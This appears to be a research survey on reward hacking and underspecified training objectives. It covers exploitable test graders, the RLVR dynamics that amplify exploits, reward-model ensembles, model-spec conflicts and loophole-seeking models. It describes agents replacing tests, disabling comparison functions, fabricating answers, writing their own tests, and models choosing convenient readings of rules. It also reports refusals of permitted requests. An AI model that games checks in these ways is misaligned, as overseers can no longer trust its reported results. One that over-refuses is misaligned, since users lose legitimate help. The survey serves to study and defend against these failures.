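On one task, the attacker first replaced the tests with its own. After the repair, it disabled a function the tests used to compare results, then disabled that function's replacement. Later it made up answers or ended the tests early. Some of these weaknesses appeared only after an earlier repair, so a list of exploits in the original grader couldn't have included them. In three independent attempts, Opus 5 failed to beat the final version.

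Careful manual repair can also leave gaps. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can also be too strict, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentions. Its high-scoring set then excludes some behaviours its author wanted. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audited tasks were chosen for their difficulty.

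This defect can make cheating more attractive. If the tests reject an agent's honest solution because of an unstated detail but accept a patch written to match the tests, the patch scores higher. If the tests reject every honest solution the agent can produce, the agent can earn a reward only by cheating.

Attempts to remove exploits can introduce the same defect. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the checks that protect honest solutions, the success rate of attacks that could read the grader fell from 63.1% to 57.5%, but honest success also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%. A developer who looked only at the attack rate would have preferred the repair without those checks, even though it was worse.

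Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known exploits. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). Some of these tests contained ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import or an expectation that contradicted the function's documentation. Discarding the tests that the reference failed wasn't enough, because the exploit also passed some of the rest. In one experiment, a language-model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A new test is useful only if the reference passes it and the exploit fails it, and running both is the reliable way to check.

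### What the rates refer to

Terminal Wrench and BenchJack are often cited alongside these audits. Terminal Wrench, the collection of exploitable command-line tasks described earlier, came out of an audit in which some agents attacked graders and others repaired them. BenchJack (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches whole benchmarks for flaws. The table uses Rajan's descriptions of both.

| Audit | Design | Sample | Result |
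|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attacks | A model writes wrong patches that pass, and the auditor runs them against the reference | 49 bug-fixing tasks | 22.4% to 57.8% of tasks |
| Rajan, training data | The auditor runs accepted patches against the reference, and a model judges the differences | 873 patches | 6.9% of patches |
| PatchDiff | The auditor runs AI-written patches against the reference, and people judge the differences | Patches that differ from the reference | 28.6% of those reviewed |
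| TestJack | A model writes new tests from the task description | 4,487 passing programs | 34.4% of programs |
| Zeng and colleagues | Agents try to cheat without seeing the grader, and a model judges their runs | 1,860 command-line tasks | 22% of tasks |
| Terminal Wrench | Agents attack graders, and a model judges their runs | 1,968 command-line tasks | 16% of tasks |
| BenchJack | An automated audit looks for flaws | 10 agent benchmarks | 219 flaws |

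The command-line audits are probably not independent, so their percentages aren't separate confirmation. Terminal Wrench contains 3,632 exploit runs, exactly the number that Zeng and colleagues report, and both audits used the same three models, although they count the affected tasks differently.

The results can't be meaningfully averaged, because some are shares of tasks and others are shares of programs. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack rejected 7.6% of the passing programs an agent wrote while trying to solve the tasks. Rajan's stronger attacker could beat the tests on 57.8% of the tasks it tried. The two figures are compatible, since an agent can solve a task properly even when the task's tests would also accept a cheat. The attack rate is evidence about the worst case, while the share of passing programs that are wrong is closer to a measure of what training is likely to produce.

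A hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. On the same tests, the rate more than doubled when Rajan switched to a newer model, and fell by almost half when that model couldn't see the reference. For Zeng and colleagues' repaired graders, the rate was five times as high when the attacker could read the code.

An agent can have a cheating rate of zero even when the graders have gaps. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks, and it failed to cheat on any of them. Rajan then damaged the reference outputs for 40 of the tasks in known ways, such as rescaling or shuffling them, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables with other values missing. The agent had looked for shortcuts but hadn't found these gaps.

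### Whether training learns an available exploit

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where rewards come from automatic checks, an agent receives the same reward for an exploit as for a correct program. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete training record can't show whether the passing answers include exploits, because the grader would have given the same scores either way. A rising score could therefore come from better work, more cheating, or both.

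They also work out when exploits become more common relative to correct answers. In a simplified model of training:

**growth of log(exploits ÷ correct answers) = p(1 − p) × (leakage + q × d²)**

Here p is the chance that an answer passes, q is the share of passing answers that are exploits, and d measures how much the model changes that produce more exploits differ from those that produce more correct answers. Leakage can be negative, but it is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so exploits that are already common tend to spread faster.

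In one simulation, correctness improved throughout when exploits initially made up 10% of passing answers, improved and then declined when they made up 30%, and declined from the beginning when they made up 50%. The tests were the same each time, so their weaknesses alone didn't determine the outcome.

Moya and colleagues found a more extreme result with a small language model that had to replace a series of digits. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first taught the model to copy the wrong answers, so the experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit but gives little evidence about how often a model would discover one.

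The training method can also reinforce rare exploits strongly. A common method called GRPO generates a group of answers to each problem and compares their scores. If k of the K answers pass and the rest all get the same lower score, the strength of the push towards each passing answer is:

**√( (K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (K · k) )**

With 16 answers per problem, a passing answer's normalized advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 0.97 if eight pass and zero if they all do. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems where the model otherwise fails.

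Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied audits in a programming environment where a model could pass by supplying its own tests. They began with a model that already cheated in 24.2% of its answers. They trained it for 40 more steps without audits, and the rate averaged 53.4% over the last ten. They then used a complete test suite to check a third of the passing answers, starting with problems where few answers passed, and scored each exploit they caught well below an ordinary failure. Cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps. When they checked the same share of answers in a random order, the cheating rate stayed between 36% and 52%.

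Correcting the score without this extra penalty worked less well. Li and colleagues checked every passing answer in three runs and gave exploits the same score as an ordinary failure, but 1%, 8% and 21% of answers were still exploits near the end of the runs. If all the passing answers in a group are exploits, every answer in the group now gets the same score and the model learns nothing from it. Fixing an objective after a model has learned an exploit may therefore leave some of the behaviour in place, at least for a while.

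Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from ordinary weak tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used about 105 additional ones. The runs were otherwise the same, and Zhang had registered the main comparisons in advance. After 400 steps, the model trained with the additional tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems, and Zhang put the difference at no more than 0.75 points.

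The weak tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in 47.6% of them. But the share of these wrong programs didn't grow during training, and the model made the same mistakes before training.

The two studies may have had different results because the exploits were of different kinds. Li and colleagues' model could use one trick on every problem, so success with it on one problem encouraged the model to use it on the next. The mistakes in Zhang's experiment were specific to individual problems and mostly looked like honest attempts, so the model had little to generalise from. Zhang's models were also small and trained only briefly, so larger models might behave differently.

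An exploit can't spread if the model never tries it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about any trait training may favour, such as a habit or style. Traits that accompany high reward become more common even when nothing rewards them directly, but a trait that appears in none of the model's answers can't increase. The chance that training picks up an exploit only a strong attacker finds may therefore be close to zero until the model can find it too.

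Training on many different tasks might encourage more general cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded. A habit of looking for what the grader checks could help on every task, unlike a trick that beats only one test suite. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis.

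The evidence for this tendency is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions did what the grader wanted more often. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Neither experiment directly tests the prediction about varied training, which would require varying the range of tasks while keeping compute fixed.

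The model about to be trained may be the most useful attacker for estimating what training will reward. Before training, Zhang took 16 answers from the model to each problem and recorded how often the weak tests accepted an answer that the additional tests rejected. This rate closely predicted on which problems training would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The check takes little compute, but it can't find an exploit that the model discovers only later in training. A strong attacker that can read the grader is better for finding the worst case, though many of its exploits may never occur in training. An auditor could run both attackers on the same tests and report a rate for each, along with what the attacker could see and how many attempts it had.

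## Disagreement among models trained on the same preferences or rules

An auditor can look for flaws in a test suite directly, because running the tests shows whether any given program passes. With human preferences and written rules, a person or a model must first interpret them before judging a case. Researchers therefore often use an easier check for these objectives, which is to compare several models trained on the same preferences or rules and look for cases the models handle differently. If the models disagree on a case, the objective may not specify how to handle it.

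This check only samples models that already exist, so it can't reveal a high-scoring behaviour that none of them has learned. Unlike DivDis, which trained classifiers to disagree, it doesn't push the models to behave differently. Models can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the objective, for example because one is less capable.

### Reward models with the same accuracy

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The standard assumption is:

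**chance that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)**

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as 12 and 11. This doesn't affect how one reward model ranks the responses to one prompt, but it makes scores from different reward models hard to compare. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

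They then tested how far the preferences determine the rest. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. At the largest size, three billion parameters, the 25 models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models agreed much less once responses were optimised against them. The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. Reward models also gave clearly lower scores to a response selected using another model, especially if the two models came from different pretraining runs. When Eisenstein and colleagues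 trained a policy by reinforcement learning against one reward model, agreement between reward models fell further. The held-out comparisons hadn't shown this because optimisation produces responses unlike the ones that people had compared.

### Penalising responses that divide the reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can use their disagreement as a warning during training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble (a group of models that score the same response). One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

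**combined score = mean − λ · variance**

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 1. Response B gets 4 from one of them and 0.5 from each of the others. With λ at 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests, the results are:

| Combined score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Lowest | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus λ times the variance | 1.0 | 0.22 |

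The mean prefers B, so a policy could earn more by exploiting the one generous model. The other two methods prefer A.

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then chose the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. When they used the lowest score across the smaller models, or penalised variance among their scores, the true score never began to fall as optimisation continued. Final performance was up to about 30% better than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% better with the flipped labels. Using the mean score worked less well, because the true score eventually declined when labels were flipped.

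In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the problem on their own, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

The set-up may somewhat overstate how well ensembles work in practice. The large reward model served as the measure of quality, so exploiting any weakness it shared with the small ones would have counted as an improvement.

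### Tricks that every reward model liked

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and were less optimistic, though they found that ensembles helped. With the largest reward models, the highest-scoring sampled summary beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time when scored by a single reward model, 87.3% when scored by an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when the members came from separate pretraining runs. Those runs used different samples of text as well as different random seeds, which may explain part of the advantage.

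But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways of gaming the reward that no ensemble prevented. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. A model trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the source. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that optimisation had moved the responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same mistaken way.

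The amount of gaming detected also depended on the evaluator. A language model that had never seen the preference data detected more gaming than a large reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble.

Newer experiments have had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), for instance, describes a model that learned school mathematics from the judgements of other models. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy fell. The model seemed to have found answers that fooled all the evaluators.

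To save compute, developers tend towards ensembles whose members share more parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several such designs, including one network with several output layers. Eisenstein and colleagues got the most useful variety from separate pretraining, so these designs probably lose some of the benefit.

Caution can also be the wrong response to disagreement. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using eight judges, of which only six, three or one accepted the correct answer, depending on the setup. Taking the lowest score works badly here because a correct answer gets zero if even one judge wrongly rejects it. Their method, which rewards a set of answers for satisfying different judges, performed better than using either the lowest score or the mean minus the standard deviation.

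### Why the spread can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what disagreement measures. Suppose J judges score responses on a common scale, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then:

**variance of the average judge's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)**

**expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J**

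The two quantities always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1, they come to:

| Correlation between errors | Error left after averaging | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Among groups of equally accurate judges, those that agree most have the least reliable average, because their errors don't cancel.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on judges' scores alone can separate an answer's quality from a bias the judges share. If three judges give a long-winded answer 8, 8 and 9, it may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may overrate long answers by about 3 points. To tell which, a developer needs some outside measure of quality or an extra assumption.

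*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly averaging reward models reduces reward hacking when the models come from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. But adding runs only brings the average closer to the mean of that distribution, which still contains every error the runs share.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, averaging four judges reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all four. In a separate test on school mathematics, choosing responses by the average score of five judges gave 2.8 percentage points more correct answers than choosing by one judge's score. No other way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The model that wrote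 the responses solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

Older evidence also suggests that disagreement is a poor guide to where a reward model is wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who asked for new labels on the cases where their reward models disagreed and did no better than with randomly chosen cases. Gleave and Irving suggested this was because all their reward models came from the same pretrained model.

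### Three hundred thousand conflicts between values

Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a long public document containing general principles, detailed rules and examples. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to look for places where such a document is unclear or contradicts itself.

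The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had drawn from real conversations with Claude. They sampled 150,000 random pairs of values and, for each pair, had three models write a user request that forced a choice between the two. The models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete output, they had more than 410,000 scenarios. About 300,000 of these differed enough from one another to draw different behaviour from models.

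Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and the researchers scored the answers as follows:

1. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus describes a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it).
2. A model matches each real answer to a point on both scales.
3. The disagreement for the scenario is the standard deviation of the scores on one value or the other, whichever is larger.

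Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 on following instructions, and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on honesty. The standard deviations are about 2.1 and 0.9, and the disagreement is the larger of the two, 2.1. Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to differ by three points or more. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

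To check whether disagreement pointed to problems in the Model Spec, they gave three judging models its full text and asked whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer was flagged if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Answers flagged | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
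|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. The judges flagged all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and in 9.7% of those with the most.

### What the flagged answers reveal about the rules

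Zhang and colleagues focus on scenarios in which all five answers fail. When varied answers all fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. In one of their examples, helping with a risky request breaks a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. These rules contradict each other, which is a different fault from underspecification.

The top row of the table is closer to underspecification. In 17.9% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges accepted all five answers. In one of these, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself while others offered no alternative. The judges found all the answers equally compliant.

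In the largest group, 77% of scenarios, some answers passed and others failed. If the judges were right, the Model Spec settled most of these cases and some models didn't follow it. Disagreement is therefore better evidence that there is a problem than that the Model Spec caused it.

Most of the rise from 1.1% to 5.1% comes from a general increase in flagged answers, which would also happen if the requests with high disagreement among the OpenAI models were harder or more sensitive. Among scenarios with at least one flagged answer, all five answers were flagged in 4.6% of the random scenarios and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones.

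Differences between companies' rules probably don't fully explain the disagreement among the twelve models. The share of scenarios with five flagged answers was higher when the comparison was restricted to OpenAI's models (5.1%) than when all twelve models disagreed (3.6%). Differences in ability or training could still contribute, since the five OpenAI models include both small and large ones. Such differences clearly matter in some cases. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to a separate safety filter on that model.

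The researchers designed the scenarios to cause conflict, so none of the percentages describes ordinary conversations. That design can't explain the difference between the columns, because the random scenarios come from the same pool.

The objection to using models as judges is harder to answer. Over 5,000 answers, the three judges flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5%, and pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. Random flagging at these rates would produce about 52% agreement. This gives a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Requiring two votes out of three reduces the effect of one erratic judge, but the results still depend heavily on the voting rule. If one vote were enough to flag an answer, the figure for the scenarios with the most disagreement would rise from 9.7% to 49.4%.

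Zhang and colleagues read the cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established science. The Model Spec requires accuracy, but evidently didn't settle whether an omission counts as inaccurate.

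### Programs that give different outputs

Programming requests are easier to check because a computer can run the answers. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to decide when a model should ask the user a question. The system samples several programs from one model and runs them on the same automatically generated inputs. If any outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous. For example, a model asked only to "sort a list" may write one program that sorts in ascending order and another that sorts in descending order. The system then groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group, so that the model can ask the user about the difference.

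With GPT-4, this check flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems. After ten people answered the resulting questions, GPT-4 solved 80.8% of the problems, up from 71.0%. But the people could see the tests while they answered, so their replies may have included information an ordinary user wouldn't have. The check also cannot distinguish a request that can be read two ways from a bug in the code.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured how much programs diverge when the request is clear. They took 1,304 programming tasks and produced four ambiguous versions of each. They counted two programs as conflicting if one passed a test that the other failed.

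| Programs compared | Task set | Conflicts, clear requests | Conflicts, ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4 | HumanEval | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| All from Qwen-2.5-Coder | HumanEval | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| All from CodeLlama | BigCodeBench | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| From several models | HumanEval | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| From several models | BigCodeBench | 51.0% | 57.3% |

Half of the pairs of outputs from different models conflicted even on the clear BigCodeBench requests, so a conflict between models is very weak evidence that a request is ambiguous. Conflicts among repeated samples from one capable model are a much better signal. CodeLlama, which solved only about 6% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks, produced slightly fewer conflicts on ambiguous requests than on clear ones. An auditor should therefore use a model that can do the task and measure its conflicts on clear requests first.

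Asking the models directly whether a request was ambiguous was not a reliable substitute. Claude 3.5 identified 97% of the HumanEval requests that contained a word with two meanings, but only about half of the requests it flagged as ambiguous were. All the models in this study are old by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

A check of this kind would also miss the vague tasks, described earlier, for which a model wrote ten indistinguishable programs.

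### Readings a model doesn't know

One reason for false agreement is that the model knows only one of the valid readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example of the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film will answer Johansson every time, even though the question is ambiguous.

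Tang and colleagues use "world ambiguity" for the full set of valid answers and "model ambiguity" for the part of that set that a model can produce. To estimate model ambiguity, they ask the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more precise question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. The answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again. This filters out guesses that the model can't connect to any definite reading of the original question.

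Larger models could produce more of the valid answers to a set of ambiguous factual questions, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all. These questions tested knowledge, so we can't assume the same gap for programming or written rules. If the gap does exist there, using a weak model will understate an objective's ambiguity, and the measured ambiguity of the same document may grow as models improve.

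### Readings a model knows and passes over

A model may also recognise the intended reading and act on a different one. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave the user only one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user meant, it always correctly answered more than one.

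Model strength alone didn't predict which models used the loophole. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more than one object. The models that used it did so whether they had ten objects or 10,000.

A second experiment by Choi and colleagues tested whether models read an ambiguous rule consistently or chose whichever reading was convenient. A tax rule applies to people who "live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity". The client lives elsewhere, is unmarried and has donated. If "live in Texas and are married" belongs together, the donation is enough for the rule to apply. If "are married or have donated" belongs together, the rule doesn't apply, because the client isn't in Texas. Each model got the problem twice, with the tax rates for the two outcomes swapped the second time. Under a fixed reading, the client pays the higher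 rate once and the lower rate once, whereas a model that exploits the ambiguity changes its reading so that the client pays the lower rate both times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Qwen model showed more of this behaviour than the others.

The same approach could help with written rules. Comparing models' explanations of a rule would show agreement on its meaning even if some would act on a different reading when they had an incentive to, so an auditor would have to vary the incentive and observe what the models do. The models tested here were instructed to pursue a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the results don't show how often a model would look for loopholes without such a goal.

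### When all the models agree

The main weakness of this approach is that models may agree because they had similar training, not because the objective is clear. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which all five OpenAI models refused. The researchers consider this a violation of the Model Spec, which says that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Someone could defend the refusal by pointing to the document's emphasis on factual accuracy. The document therefore leaves room for argument, but a search for disagreement among the models would have missed this case.

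Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may be causes. Some of this correlation would exist even if the models were independent, because two careful forecasters who separately give an event a 70% chance are wrong by the same amount when it doesn't happen.

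How much agreement is suspicious depends on how much we would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that this expected agreement depends on the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent across all questions, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. But if both models always get the easiest half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60% of the rest, they match on 76% of the questions. Their accuracy is still 80%, neither has influenced the other, and they share no quirk.

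Evidence from outside the models, such as an exact check of the answer or the judgement of the people who wrote the rules, can settle a disagreement between them, but collecting enough of it can be expensive. Afrin and Shihab designed a statistical guarantee that limits how far a group of judges can overrate the response they choose. It relies on two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. They tried it on mathematics problems, where one of the measures was whether the answer was correct. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

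## How much a search can miss

A search that finds 19 ways to beat a goalie shows that at least 19 exist, but there could be thousands more. In some problems, even a careful auditor will miss differences between policies because they appear only in rare situations. Statisticians have methods for estimating how much a search has missed, but most assume a kind of sampling that diversity-seeking searches are designed to avoid.

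### One unusual branch among 1,024

Shihab and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent enters one of M branches at random. The agent chooses between two actions at every step, but its choices affect neither where it goes nor its reward, so every policy gets the best possible score. Each of M candidate policies takes an unusual action on a different branch and the ordinary action everywhere else. A developer deploys one of these policies at random, and an auditor has to work out which. The auditor can name any situation and learn exactly what the deployed policy does there.

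A question about branch 7 identifies policy 7 if that is the one deployed. Otherwise it rules out policy 7 and reveals nothing else. After questions about n different branches, the auditor has found the unusual one with probability n/M. If not, M − n candidates remain, nothing distinguishes them, and a guess is right with probability 1/(M − n). The overall chance of success is:

**n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M**

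An auditor who asks two questions has a 75% chance of identifying the right branch out of four, but needs 921 questions for a 90% chance with 1,024 branches. Changing the order of the questions would not help, because every branch looks the same until the auditor reaches the right one.

An eight-by-eight grid has 3,432 shortest paths from one corner to the opposite one. An auditor can still identify the path a deployed policy takes with 14 questions, by asking which way the policy moves at the start, following that move, and asking again from the new square. The first answer rules out half of the paths, because half begin by going right and half by going down.

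A set of policies is hard to inspect when each policy's distinguishing behaviour appears only in a few situations that the auditor can't predict, not merely when the set is large. For example, an agent might cheat only when it encounters one particular file.

The task gets harder still if the auditor sees only sampled actions. Suppose a policy normally takes a certain action half the time but may take it 54% of the time in one of 64 situations. Detecting this takes on the order of 64/0.04², or 40,000, samples by Shihab and colleagues' formula. They budget about 830,000 samples for a practical method that scans every situation. If the action's frequency rises only to 52%, both figures quadruple.

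### Identifying one policy and listing them all

The theorem concerns identifying one deployed policy and doesn't prove that generating the whole set is slow. In the branch problem, generating the set is trivial because anyone who knows the rules can write down all 1,024 policies.

In an example from Shihab and colleagues, a list of representative policies takes no work to produce, but telling the policies apart still takes about one question per branch. This seems to contradict their conclusion that the difficulty lies in producing the list. They drew that conclusion from the case of an auditor who already has the list and a set of situations that tells the policies apart, and who needs only one question per situation.

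A search that learns by running an agent can also miss exploits that work only in rare situations. If an exploit works on only one of 1,024 branches, and each run enters a branch at random, 1,000 runs have a 38% chance of never entering the right one. A 90% chance of entering it at least once takes 2,357 runs, and the agent must also try the right action once there.

A diversity bonus would hardly help. Any two of the 1,024 policies act alike on all but two branches, so the distance between their occupancy measures is about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that rewards large differences would favour policies that differ more than these do.

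### Counting species that nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem. After two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find (Eriksson, 2026, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*). Eriksson distinguishes this question from how many species exist in total. A third quantity is the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species.

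*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these ideas to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like a captured animal, and its species could be the path it takes through the program. The rarest species found so far carry most of the information about the missing ones. If many species have turned up only once, others probably haven't turned up at all.

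The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next find is new:

**chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n**

Here n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once. To estimate the total number of kinds, Anne Chao's formula adds a term to S, the number already found:

**total number of kinds ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2 · f₂)**

f₂ is the number of kinds found exactly twice. Under the method's assumptions, the result is a lower bound, because kinds that are rare enough don't show up in the counts.

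Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing program for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths. It had reached 447 of those paths exactly once and 70 exactly twice. The chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million, and Chao's formula gave an estimate of 1,427 undiscovered paths. After 24 hours that estimate had fallen to 107, which was too low, because the fuzzer found roughly 300 more paths over the next six days. The first estimate was probably too high, since it implied a total of about 6,370 paths and the fuzzer had found only 5,392 by the end of the week.

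The number of paths had also seemed to level off at around 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, when the fuzzer suddenly found many more. The falling yield in the later rounds of the hockey search could be a similar false plateau.

The estimates are less accurate when the sample is small. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) proves a limit on the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate that holds however many kinds exist, and cites a sharper limit of 1/n, where n is the number of finds. By the sharper limit, the typical error is at most ten percentage points after 100 finds and one point after 10,000. A fuzzer reaches 10,000 finds almost immediately, but an audit that needs a language model to write every exploit may stop at a few dozen.

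### Overlap between two searchers

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two independent samples. Suppose one searcher finds 12 exploits, another finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The first searcher found 80% of the second's exploits, so its 12 may be about 80% of all the exploits:

**total ≈ 12 × 10 / 8 = 15**

Together the searchers have found 14 exploits, which suggests that one is missing. But the estimate would be the same if there were another 15 that neither searcher could find. Two language models with similar training may well miss the same exploits, just as the reward models in an ensemble shared errors that were hidden because the models agreed. The overlap between a language model and a human tester, or between a model and a random search, would be better evidence of how many exploits remain.

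### An estimate from three attacker runs

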